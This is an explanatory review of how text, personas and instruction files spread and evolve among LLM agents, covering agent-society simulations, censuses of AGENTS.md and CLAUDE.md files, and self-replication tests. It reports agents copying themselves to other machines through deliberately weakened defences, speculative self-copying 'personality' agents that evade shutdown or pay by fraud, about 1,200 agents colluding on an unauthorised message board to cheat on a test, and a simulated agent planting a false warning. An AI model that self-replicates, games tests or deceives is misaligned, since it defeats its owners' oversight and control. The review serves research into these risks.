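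If agents never read each other's files, 80 carriers would remain among 980 survivors, and the note's share would fall from 10 to 8.2 per cent. But 90 of the 900 other agents find the note and 27 of them adopt it, so the share rises to 107 in 980, or 10.9 per cent. In the Price equation, with each survivor counted as one copy of itself, selection lowers the share by 1.8 percentage points and transmission raises it by 2.8. The share keeps rising until nearly every agent has the note, and by then the owners are shutting down a fifth of the population every month.

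Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, give the general condition. When individuals learn from others at random, a rare and costly behaviour spreads if

c < (T₁ − T₂)/[v(1 − T₂)].

Here c is the share of its offspring that a carrier loses because of the behaviour. T₁ is the chance that someone without the behaviour adopts it from a carrier, T₂ is the chance that a carrier gives it up after meeting someone without it, and v is the chance that a child learns from its own parent instead of another adult. In the example c is 0.2, T₁ is 0.3, T₂ is zero and v is 1, so the note spreads because 0.2 is less than 0.3. If T₂ were 0.15, the right-hand side would fall to 0.18 and a rare note would die out.

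The standard human example is the small family. Over the past 200 years, people in very different societies have begun to have only about two children. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, found no evidence that small families make up for this with more descendants later. One explanation is that people imitate those of high status, who had fewer children to keep their position.

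Whether an agent adopts an idea it reads depends partly on its weights and instructions. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) designed ideas to spread from agent to agent and persist in their memory files. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, the most advanced models were mostly less susceptible, and a short warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all transmission.

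### Life and death in TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world in which agents compete for food and write notes for others to find. It cites dual inheritance theory, treating survival and reproduction as the biological side and the notes, which it calls artifacts, as the cultural side.

Each run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid and lasts at most 3,000 steps. An agent begins with 50 units of energy, loses one at every step and gains more by eating. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. At each step it takes one action, such as moving, stealing energy, writing an artifact or reproducing, and it can also send a message to agents nearby. Reproducing uses 50 units of energy, plus any the parent gives the child.

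In TerraLingua, a child agent inherits eight personality scores, including honesty, dominance and desire to reproduce. These scores serve as genes, but the agent receives them as lines in its prompt, so both of the simulation's inheritance systems are text. Software copies the scores with small random changes, while a model writes the artifacts. Every agent runs on the same open-weights model, a 32-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1.

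An artifact is a named piece of text, up to 500 tokens long, that stays in a cell for as long as its maker chooses. Any agent that enters the cell can read, change, take or destroy it, so an artifact can outlive its writer and reach agents of any family. Most artifacts were greetings or lists of where to find food. Others divided up the territory or combined earlier notes into survival guides. Late in one run, some artifacts contained orders for all beings to report to a command hub, and others were manifestos for freedom written in response. One agent falsely warned that food was scarce in the south, hoping to keep others away. Any agent that believed and repeated this warning would have spread a text that led it to miss food.

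### Tracing the descent of artifacts

The researchers used another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to work out which artifacts descended from which. They gave it what the agent had seen, remembered and reasoned when it wrote an artifact, along with a list of earlier artifacts. The model picked out those that had influenced the new text and rated its confidence in each link. The depth of a lineage is the length of its longest chain of links that each have a confidence of at least 0.7.

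The researchers ran the standard world and seven variants five times each. The table gives averages for five of the eight.

| Version | Steps before the run ended | Artifacts per agent | Deepest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 | 175 |
| No closing remarks in the prompt | 1,590 | 2.3 | 152 |
| Agents see 20 past steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 | 200 |
| 20 past steps and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 | 102 |
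| Agents can write artifacts but not read them | 2,251 | 3.3 | 51 |

Lineages were much shallower when agents couldn't read artifacts, even though those populations lasted longer, which is good evidence that reading matters. But the method still found a chain of 51 links between texts that no agent could read, so it also counts other kinds of resemblance as descent. Agents could still repeat themselves from memory or pick up ideas from messages. With the same weights and similar prompts, they might also have written similar notes independently.

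Depth doesn't measure generations of agents either. An agent takes one action per step and lives for at most 100 steps, so a single agent could have written all 51 texts in such a chain. A chain of 175 needs at least two agents.

TerraLingua concludes that showing agents more of the past did not help culture develop. Populations in that variant died out sooner, but they produced the deepest lineages of any variant, in less than half the time. The longer histories may also have given Claude more earlier artifacts to link to when tracing lineages, which could explain part of the greater depth.

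In the standard world, only about 0.4 per cent of artifacts received a medium or high score for novelty. Artifacts in that world had an average complexity of 0.68, compared with 0.60 when agents couldn't read artifacts. The complexity score combines measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, compressibility and predictability.

### Artifacts and the number of offspring

The researchers did not compare how many offspring agents had according to which artifacts they had read, so the results can't show whether any text helped or harmed its readers' reproduction. Populations lasted about a third longer when artifacts were unreadable, which does not suggest that reading helped, though the researchers think this was because those agents had less to process. A direct test would hide one artifact from a randomly chosen half of the agents and count the offspring in each group.

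The system prompt, which the researchers wrote, clearly did affect reproduction. In a variant where it urged agents to create and innovate, they produced 9.6 artifacts each, neglected food and hardly reproduced. The populations died out after 108 steps on average. Every agent in those runs had the same instruction, so selection could not favour a different one.

Every variant involved selection, because agents that failed to find food died. The closest to a control was a variant without personality scores, so children had none to inherit. Its artifacts were as complex as those in the standard world, so elaborate artifacts apparently don't depend on selection among inherited personalities.

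The prompt influenced both how much agents wrote and what they wrote. Its closing remarks state that agents have "no set goal" but then suggest exploring, cooperating, competing and fighting. Without these remarks, agents wrote fewer than half as many artifacts, although lineages were nearly as deep. One guide assigned jobs according to openness and conscientiousness, two of the personality scores, and the freedom manifestos urged beings to seek their own goals, much as the closing remarks do.

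It is also unclear how much of the transmission was horizontal. On average, an artifact reached 41 per cent of the agents in its own community and 6 per cent of those outside. But the researchers identified communities partly from exchanges of artifacts, which makes some of this gap inevitable. They also gave the most weight to links between parents and children, so many of an artifact's readers may have been relatives of its writer.

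In Chassang's own simulation, text directly affects reproduction. Agents grow hops and barley, trade them to make beer, and divide the beer between giving it to humans and expanding their own farms. Each agent follows a short written constitution, and those that invest more in expansion acquire more farms. Selfish agents soon displaced those instructed only to give humans half the beer. Sharing lasted longer when agents were also instructed to refuse trade with selfish partners, but it still declined.

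Selection may not be the only cause of this decline. The agents also revised their constitutions after each round to become more productive, which could have weakened the rule about sharing even if every farm had expanded equally.

### Three agents and a decaying store

In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) removed birth, death and nearly everything except the text. Three agents work in cycles and remember nothing from one cycle to the next. Their system prompt is "You are a curious and creative agent. Explore and play!", and a second message contains the cycle number and an instruction to continue their work. They can send messages and read or write named entries in a shared store.

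The older an entry in the store is, the more likely its letters and digits are to be garbled, with the probability reaching one half at ten cycles. After about 16 cycles, the software deletes the entry. Adding to an entry does not refresh its older parts, so information lasts longer only if an agent writes it out again. Agents must rewrite a name at least six times for it to survive a whole run of 100 cycles.

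Jones and Hauert ran this ten times. Five runs had two Kimi agents and one Gemini agent, and the other five had one agent each from Claude, Kimi and Gemini. The agents used the store in three ways.

- In four runs, agents kept adding to a few long entries and reading them again, although 38 to 52 per cent of the stored text they read was garbled.
- In another four, they wrote new entries each cycle and read them in the next, which kept the garbled share between 5 and 18 per cent.
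- In the remaining two, they used the names of entries as a memory, since names stay intact until deletion. They invented 824 names in one run and 1,690 in the other, and never opened many of the entries.

Each combination of models produced all three strategies, so runs with the same weights and prompts developed different habits. Since the agents remembered nothing, the store and their messages must have carried those habits from cycle to cycle. Chance in the first few cycles probably determined which habit each run developed.

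The agents' vocabulary also supports this. Jones and Hauert separated words that appeared in only one run from words that appeared in several, which may come from the models' training. Some of the single-run words, such as the name "Aetheria", stayed in use for at least 20 cycles, longer than any entry could last. Jones and Hauert regard this as culture in Sperber's sense, because agents kept the words in use by reconstructing them from damaged text.

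### What the weights contributed

Other patterns varied by model. In early tests, Claude produced 3.7 times as much text as Kimi and 7.2 times as much as Gemini. Claude and Kimi usually checked their messages, but Gemini did so only about a quarter of the time.

The influence of the weights was clearest when agents tried to open an entry before finding out which entries existed. Claude and Kimi guessed practical names such as "current_task", while Gemini tried names such as "dream_log" and "chronoscape_story". All three had the same instructions and no memory of the store, so these differences most likely came from training. If an agent then writes an entry under the name it guessed, a preference in its weights becomes text that agents running on other models will read.

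The prompt also affected what agents did. In almost every run, agents put the cycle number in their entry names, presumably because the prompt supplied it. Jones and Hauert found that the words "curious" and "creative" did not keep agents active without an instruction to explore and play. When they also asked for research, agents tended to begin with project management or imitation academic papers. Jones and Hauert describe the agents' cooperation as spontaneous, but the description of one tool invited agents to discover others they could "collaborate with".

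These agents have no descendants, so the experiment can't show whether a text affects its carriers' reproduction. Selection could act only on the text, by favouring entries that agents chose to rewrite, and no run removed that choice. Jones and Hauert also acknowledge that they ran no version without decay, so they can't say whether decay caused the behaviour. They compared each run with shuffled versions of its own text and found that themes recurred over long intervals more than expected by chance. Shuffling can't distinguish themes that agents read in the store from themes that the models kept returning to on their own. A run in which agents could write to the store but not read it would test this.

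### From simulations to agents in use

These simulations can show that text can carry habits between agents with no shared memory, and they let researchers rerun a society with one thing changed. They are much less reliable for estimating how often text carries habits this way elsewhere. *The PIMMUR Principles* found that behaviour earlier studies of simulated societies had called emergent often vanished or reversed when the prompts no longer revealed what the experimenters were looking for.

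Training data can also make results misleading. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, criticised an experiment in which pairs of models earned a reward for choosing the same word, and populations came to agree on one. They argued that the models may have recognised a well-known game and reproduced its usual result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that contamination can spoil some experiments, but argues that groups of models can still organise themselves in ways that depend on the model.

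Arbitrary details can provide evidence of inheritance without settling this dispute. A model could write a collaboration wiki, as some TerraLingua agents did, because its training data contained many wikis. It is much less likely to produce the same invented place name for dozens of cycles in one run, and in no other, unless the name passes through the store. Changing the name in the store halfway through a run would test this.

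Both simulations probably exaggerate how readily working agents take up each other's text, because their agents had no job to do. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents without a task or an identity were more susceptible to ideas spreading among agents. Deployed agents usually have both. Most also depend on an owner to copy them, whereas TerraLingua's agents could reproduce whenever they had enough energy.

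Horizontal transmission also occurs outside simulations. In July 2026, about 1,200 separately run OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test, according to Greenblatt (2026). Chassang argues that ideas and methods replicated in this incident, though the agents apparently made no full copies of themselves.

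## Observations of agents in use and tests of replication

Owners keep most of the text that their agents inherit in private folders, but software projects publish a good deal of it. Many programmers now keep a file of instructions for coding agents in a project's code repository. Anyone can read public repositories on GitHub, so researchers can see how these instructions spread and change without running an experiment.

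### Instruction files in public code

In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) examined 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026. Of these, 26.3 per cent had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top level, as did 59.6 per cent of the 89 most popular. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. The instructions mixed facts about the project with rules for working on it, such as checking the work before declaring it done.

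Projects rarely copy whole files from one another. Only 1.0 per cent of the instruction sets were near-duplicates of another owner's file, and 3.4 per cent shared a paragraph word for word with the files of at least two other owners. Single lines are copied more often. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) reports that 28.7 per cent of the lines in rule files for Cursor, another coding tool, were exact duplicates across 401 repositories. Developers took them from similar projects, public collections of templates and the makers of software they used. Instructions about how the model should behave, which are the lines most like a persona or a goal, were duplicates more often than facts about the project.

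Scaffolds and other programs supply some of the text in agents' instructions, which can therefore include passages that neither the agent nor its owner wrote. In Zarzycki's census, 11.5 per cent of the instruction sets had the opening line that Claude Code writes when a user asks it to create the file. Next.js, a toolkit for building websites, had inserted a block in 44 projects warning the model that the toolkit may have changed since the model was trained.

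A shared paragraph isn't enough to show which project copied from the other, or whether both copied from a third. Forks would be more informative. A fork is a copy of a whole repository that someone makes to develop separately, so it starts with its parent's instruction file, and GitHub records which repository it came from. Forking is the closest thing in public code to cloning an agent's workspace, but Zarzycki's census left forks out.

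A new version of a scaffold can change the effect of existing text. Claude Code ignored AGENTS.md in the *Memorix* tests, but it has read the file since September 2026. The census found 2,566 projects that had only an AGENTS.md, and in most of them Claude Code can now take instructions from the unchanged file.

### Growth and sudden loss

Four in five of the instruction sets had changed since they were created. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found no clear pattern in when people edit AGENTS.md files, and most edits seemed to be small adjustments to instructions.

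In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 individual instructions in 1,867 repositories, rather than whole files. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its recorded history. Liu's chains of notes and Wang and colleagues' summaries lost information because each writer had to fit it into a short text. Instruction files have no such limit, so an editor can just add a line.

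Chakrabarti's explanation for the growth is that adding an instruction is easy, while deleting one is risky for anybody who no longer knows why it is there. If a is the number of times someone has saved changes to the file since an instruction first appeared, the fitted chance that the latest change deletes it is

h(a) = 0.072 × e^(−0.222a).

The chance that an instruction is deleted individually falls from 5.8 per cent at the first change to 0.8 per cent at the tenth. Multiplying the chances of surviving each change implies that 74.5 per cent of instructions would never be deleted this way. The pattern might also arise if bad instructions disappeared early and left the good ones, but a model of that process fitted the data worse. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which fits the idea that they remembered the reasons for them.

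About two thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost in wholesale rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as changes that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, though some of the removed instructions may have survived in different words. In the 52 files with a long enough record, growth resumed after the rewrite and was faster than before. Small edits are therefore fairly unlikely to remove an old instruction from such a file, and its survival depends mainly on whether somebody rewrites the whole file.

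Chakrabarti also had language models maintain a prompt over 51 rounds by trial and error. When the models could not leave comments explaining why they had added each instruction, the prompts ended up with about three times as many instructions as the reference version. With comments, the prompts had 1.4 per cent more instructions than the reference and worked equally well. In a shorter test, though, comments taken from unrelated tasks kept prompts at least as small, so it is less certain that the explanations themselves made the difference.

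The tendency to accumulate text varied with the model's weights. Without comments, prompts maintained by Claude Haiku 4.5 grew to 1.7 times the reference size, and those maintained by Claude Opus 5 grew to 6.7 times. This is a mutation bias towards longer files, and in this test it was stronger in the more capable model, Opus 5.

### Who wrote the text

Some coding agents add a marker to the changes they save. Zarzycki found that 17.7 per cent of the instruction sets had a marker on the change that created them, and 36.4 per cent had a marker on at least one later edit. About a quarter of all 106,279 changes to instruction files had a marker.

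These figures can't show how much of the text agents wrote. Only some tools add markers, and 88 per cent of projects with any recent markers had Claude's. A marker also doesn't show whether the agent composed a sentence or its owner dictated it. Some projects forbid markers. Among projects with rules about how to describe a change, 7.5 per cent prohibited crediting AI, about twice as many as required it. An agent that obeys this rule while editing its own instructions leaves no sign that it made the edit.

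Occasionally the text shows where it came from. *Beyond the Prompt* found a rule file with a line that began "Okay, I can help you summarize this pattern", presumably because someone had saved a chatbot's whole reply.

Just over half of Zarzycki's instruction sets included rules about the instruction files themselves. Like the mutation prompts in Promptbreeder, these rules govern how a text is revised and are copied along with it. A rule to record every lesson would make a file grow faster than a rule to keep it short. Comparing forks that began with different rules for revision would show how much these rules affect the content of later versions.

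### Personality files and agents that edit their own

No similar census appears to exist for SOUL.md, the file that holds an OpenClaw agent's persona. Owners can share these files as easily as coding rules, but how often they do so is unknown. OpenClaw recommends keeping the workspace in a private repository, which makes the files hard for researchers to collect. Every new installation also starts with the same template, so unrelated agents may have similar personas only because they share that template and a model.

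The best public account of agents editing their own files concerns the OpenClaw agents at Northeastern University that Shapira and colleagues studied. According to Bau Lab, the agents needed email, so they installed a mail program and wrote down how they had set it up. When a restart removed software that their browser needed, they reinstalled it and wrote a script to prevent the problem from recurring. These changes are guided variation, but they concern tools and working methods, and none involves an agent replacing its owner's goal.

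Bau Lab writes that nobody told the agents how to do these things, and that some repairs happened at three in the morning without anyone asking. Those claims need to be checked against the agents' records, because the page is partly the agents' own work. Its introductions come from "each agent or their collaborators", so a reader can't tell which sentences a person wrote. Shapira and colleagues, who observed the agents closely, found that the agent Ash kept asking people for directions. The lab publishes a log of edits to the files of another agent, Flux, which can show when a line changed but probably not who suggested the change.

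Posts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, are harder still to interpret. A person can pose as an agent or tell an agent what to post, and the result looks the same as a post the agent chose to write. A popular post about agents escaping their owners is therefore poor evidence that any agent's files contain that aim.

### An agent that spreads as text

A working copy of an OpenClaw agent needs only the agent's files, the free scaffold and access to a model, so such an agent could in principle spread without its weights being copied. In a harmless case, an owner asks an assistant to set up a copy on a rented server overnight, and by morning two agents have the same persona and stated aims. In March 2026, AI safety researchers began to discuss what might happen if nobody supervised the copy, or if agents made copies nobody had requested. They called such agents personality self-replicators.

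If several of these agents existed, their files would soon differ, because agents revise their notes and instructions as they work. The versions that copied themselves most would become more common, so later agents should be better at spreading and more inclined to do it. An agent might also work out which changes would help and launch a copy with those changes, which would add guided variation to selection. Neither process requires the agent to want anything.

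People who make this argument don't expect such agents to threaten humanity's survival. They compare the probable damage to that of computer viruses, and consider agents that could copy their own weights much more dangerous. They worry about agents that spread by copying text because this takes less skill and could therefore happen sooner. They accept that these agents might be easy to stop, since a hosting company can switch off the server, a model provider can refuse the requests and a bank can block payments. Many lines of agents might also die out on their own if most changes to their files made them less effective.

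One objection raised in the discussion is that a capable model is expensive to run all day, and an agent that tried to pay by fraud might not find much money or many willing suppliers. Another is that agents are too passive. An OpenClaw user reported that the agent rarely did anything without permission and attributed this to the model's training. If that is right, the weights offer some protection, because an instruction to spread would conflict with a trained disposition, and Saebo and colleagues' coding agents tended to abandon instructions of that kind. This protection would be lost if somebody retrained an open-weights model to be less cautious.

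Others disliked the word "personality", because part of an agent's character comes from its weights. The reply was that the agent only needs to copy its files, since it can use a model that is already running. That is true of copying, but the same files can affect models differently, which is a problem for the evolutionary part of the argument. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the same persona and memories improved Gemma's compliance with rules and made almost no difference to GLM's. A self-replicating agent that switched models to escape a ban might keep its files but lose its tendency to spread.

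Participants also disagreed about whether the agents would do harm. Some expected the first ones to be numerous and incompetent, and thought they would serve as a useful warning. One argued that most self-copying agents would be beneficial, since honest trade makes up far more of the economy than crime. That seems too optimistic if selection is at work, because an agent that spends effort on useful work will leave fewer copies than one that doesn't, unless the work pays for the extra copies.

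### Persona texts that people carry

People have already spread texts that recreate a chatbot's persona. In 2025, some users who had become attached to a persona posted text that others could paste into their own chats to bring out a similar one. Such a persona can outlast the conversation in which it arose and appear in the chats of people who have never met.

The chatbot in these cases can't post or paste anything, so a text spreads only if people find it moving, amusing or worth arguing about. This is ordinary human culture about a chatbot, and it provides little evidence about whether agents would spread text without help. Here too, resemblance between texts is weak evidence of inheritance, because many of these people talk to the same model, which could produce similar texts for each of them.

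### What copies received in replication tests

RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, had already considered agents that spread without their weights. It called this case "API only" (an API is the connection through which software uses a provider's model). The people who later warned about personality files credit RepliBench with the idea. It has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, taking a model's weights, setting up copies on other computers and keeping them running. An agent that relies on a provider's model doesn't need to take the weights. The five models tested did well on many of the tasks, but Black and colleagues concluded that none was yet a credible threat.

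UK AISI, the British government institute that ran the tests, explains that RepliBench examines each step of replication separately. A model probably can't replicate on its own unless it can do every step, and even then it might fail to combine them. The scores measure what a model can do, not how an agent's text changes during copying.

In a test on a controlled network in May 2026, Palisade Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley, instructed models to gain access to other computers and copy themselves there. Each successful copy included the weights, scaffold and prompt, and could repeat the process on another machine. An agent running on the open-weights model Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts, depending on the conditions, and one running on the smaller Qwen3.6-27B reached 33 per cent.

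Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of its replication attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent, but both copied Qwen's weights rather than their own. The copies therefore inherited text from one model and ran on the weights of another. If Claude's high success rate came from its own weights, its copies would presumably succeed only about as often as other Qwen agents, and the advantage would disappear after one generation.

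Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports reservations from Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist. The researchers had deliberately left weaknesses in the test computers, and O'Reilly thinks a company with even moderate monitoring would notice an agent sending 100 gigabytes to each new machine. The models were also following orders, so the tests measured their ability to spread but not their inclination.

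*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with models small enough to run on cheap household devices. A 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes, at 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 500-word note would take about half an hour.

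In a separate test on eight simulated devices, the open-weights model GLM-5.2 completed the full copying cycle, reaching all eight in four of five trials. In March, people discussing personality self-replicators had taken some comfort from the weakness of open-weights models at long tasks, because it meant a few providers could block any capable agent. GLM-5.2's result makes this weakness less reassuring, but the researchers had simplified the test by removing the devices' normal protections, and they regard the result as an upper bound on success in real conditions.

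GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the simulated devices were too small for it. The devices that received copies therefore didn't hold the model directing the spread, and shutting down that server would presumably have stopped the spread. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication at all. That seems fair if self-replication means that each copy can make the next one unaided. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Those models would remove the need for a separate server only if they also fit on the devices.

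Neither Palisade nor Anthropic appears to have published measurements of how text changed across generations. If Palisade's agents copied the prompt exactly, selection would have had no variants to act on. A replication test could also test for evolution if each copy added a short note for its successor and researchers compared the notes after five or ten generations.

### Looking for selection in use

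There is no publicly documented case of selection making a self-spreading goal more common among agents in use. In May 2026, O'Reilly knew of nobody who had released a self-copying program that carried its own language model. The OpenAI agents on the message board apparently spread methods without copying themselves. In public repositories, text is clearly copied and changed, but the rules mostly concern code, testing and ways of working, and the studies did not count how many new projects each version led to.

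The lack of reports is less reassuring for text than for weights. O'Reilly's point about sending 100 gigabytes doesn't apply to a folder of 50 kilobytes, and a copied assistant that starts using a hosted model looks much like a new customer. Model providers are probably in the best position to notice, because an OpenClaw agent sends its startup files with every request. A provider could count the accounts that send nearly the same persona file and check whether versions with instructions to make more copies are spreading faster than the others. It would still have to find out whether the owners or the agents had made the copies, and it would miss any agent that had moved to an open-weights model on somebody else's hardware.
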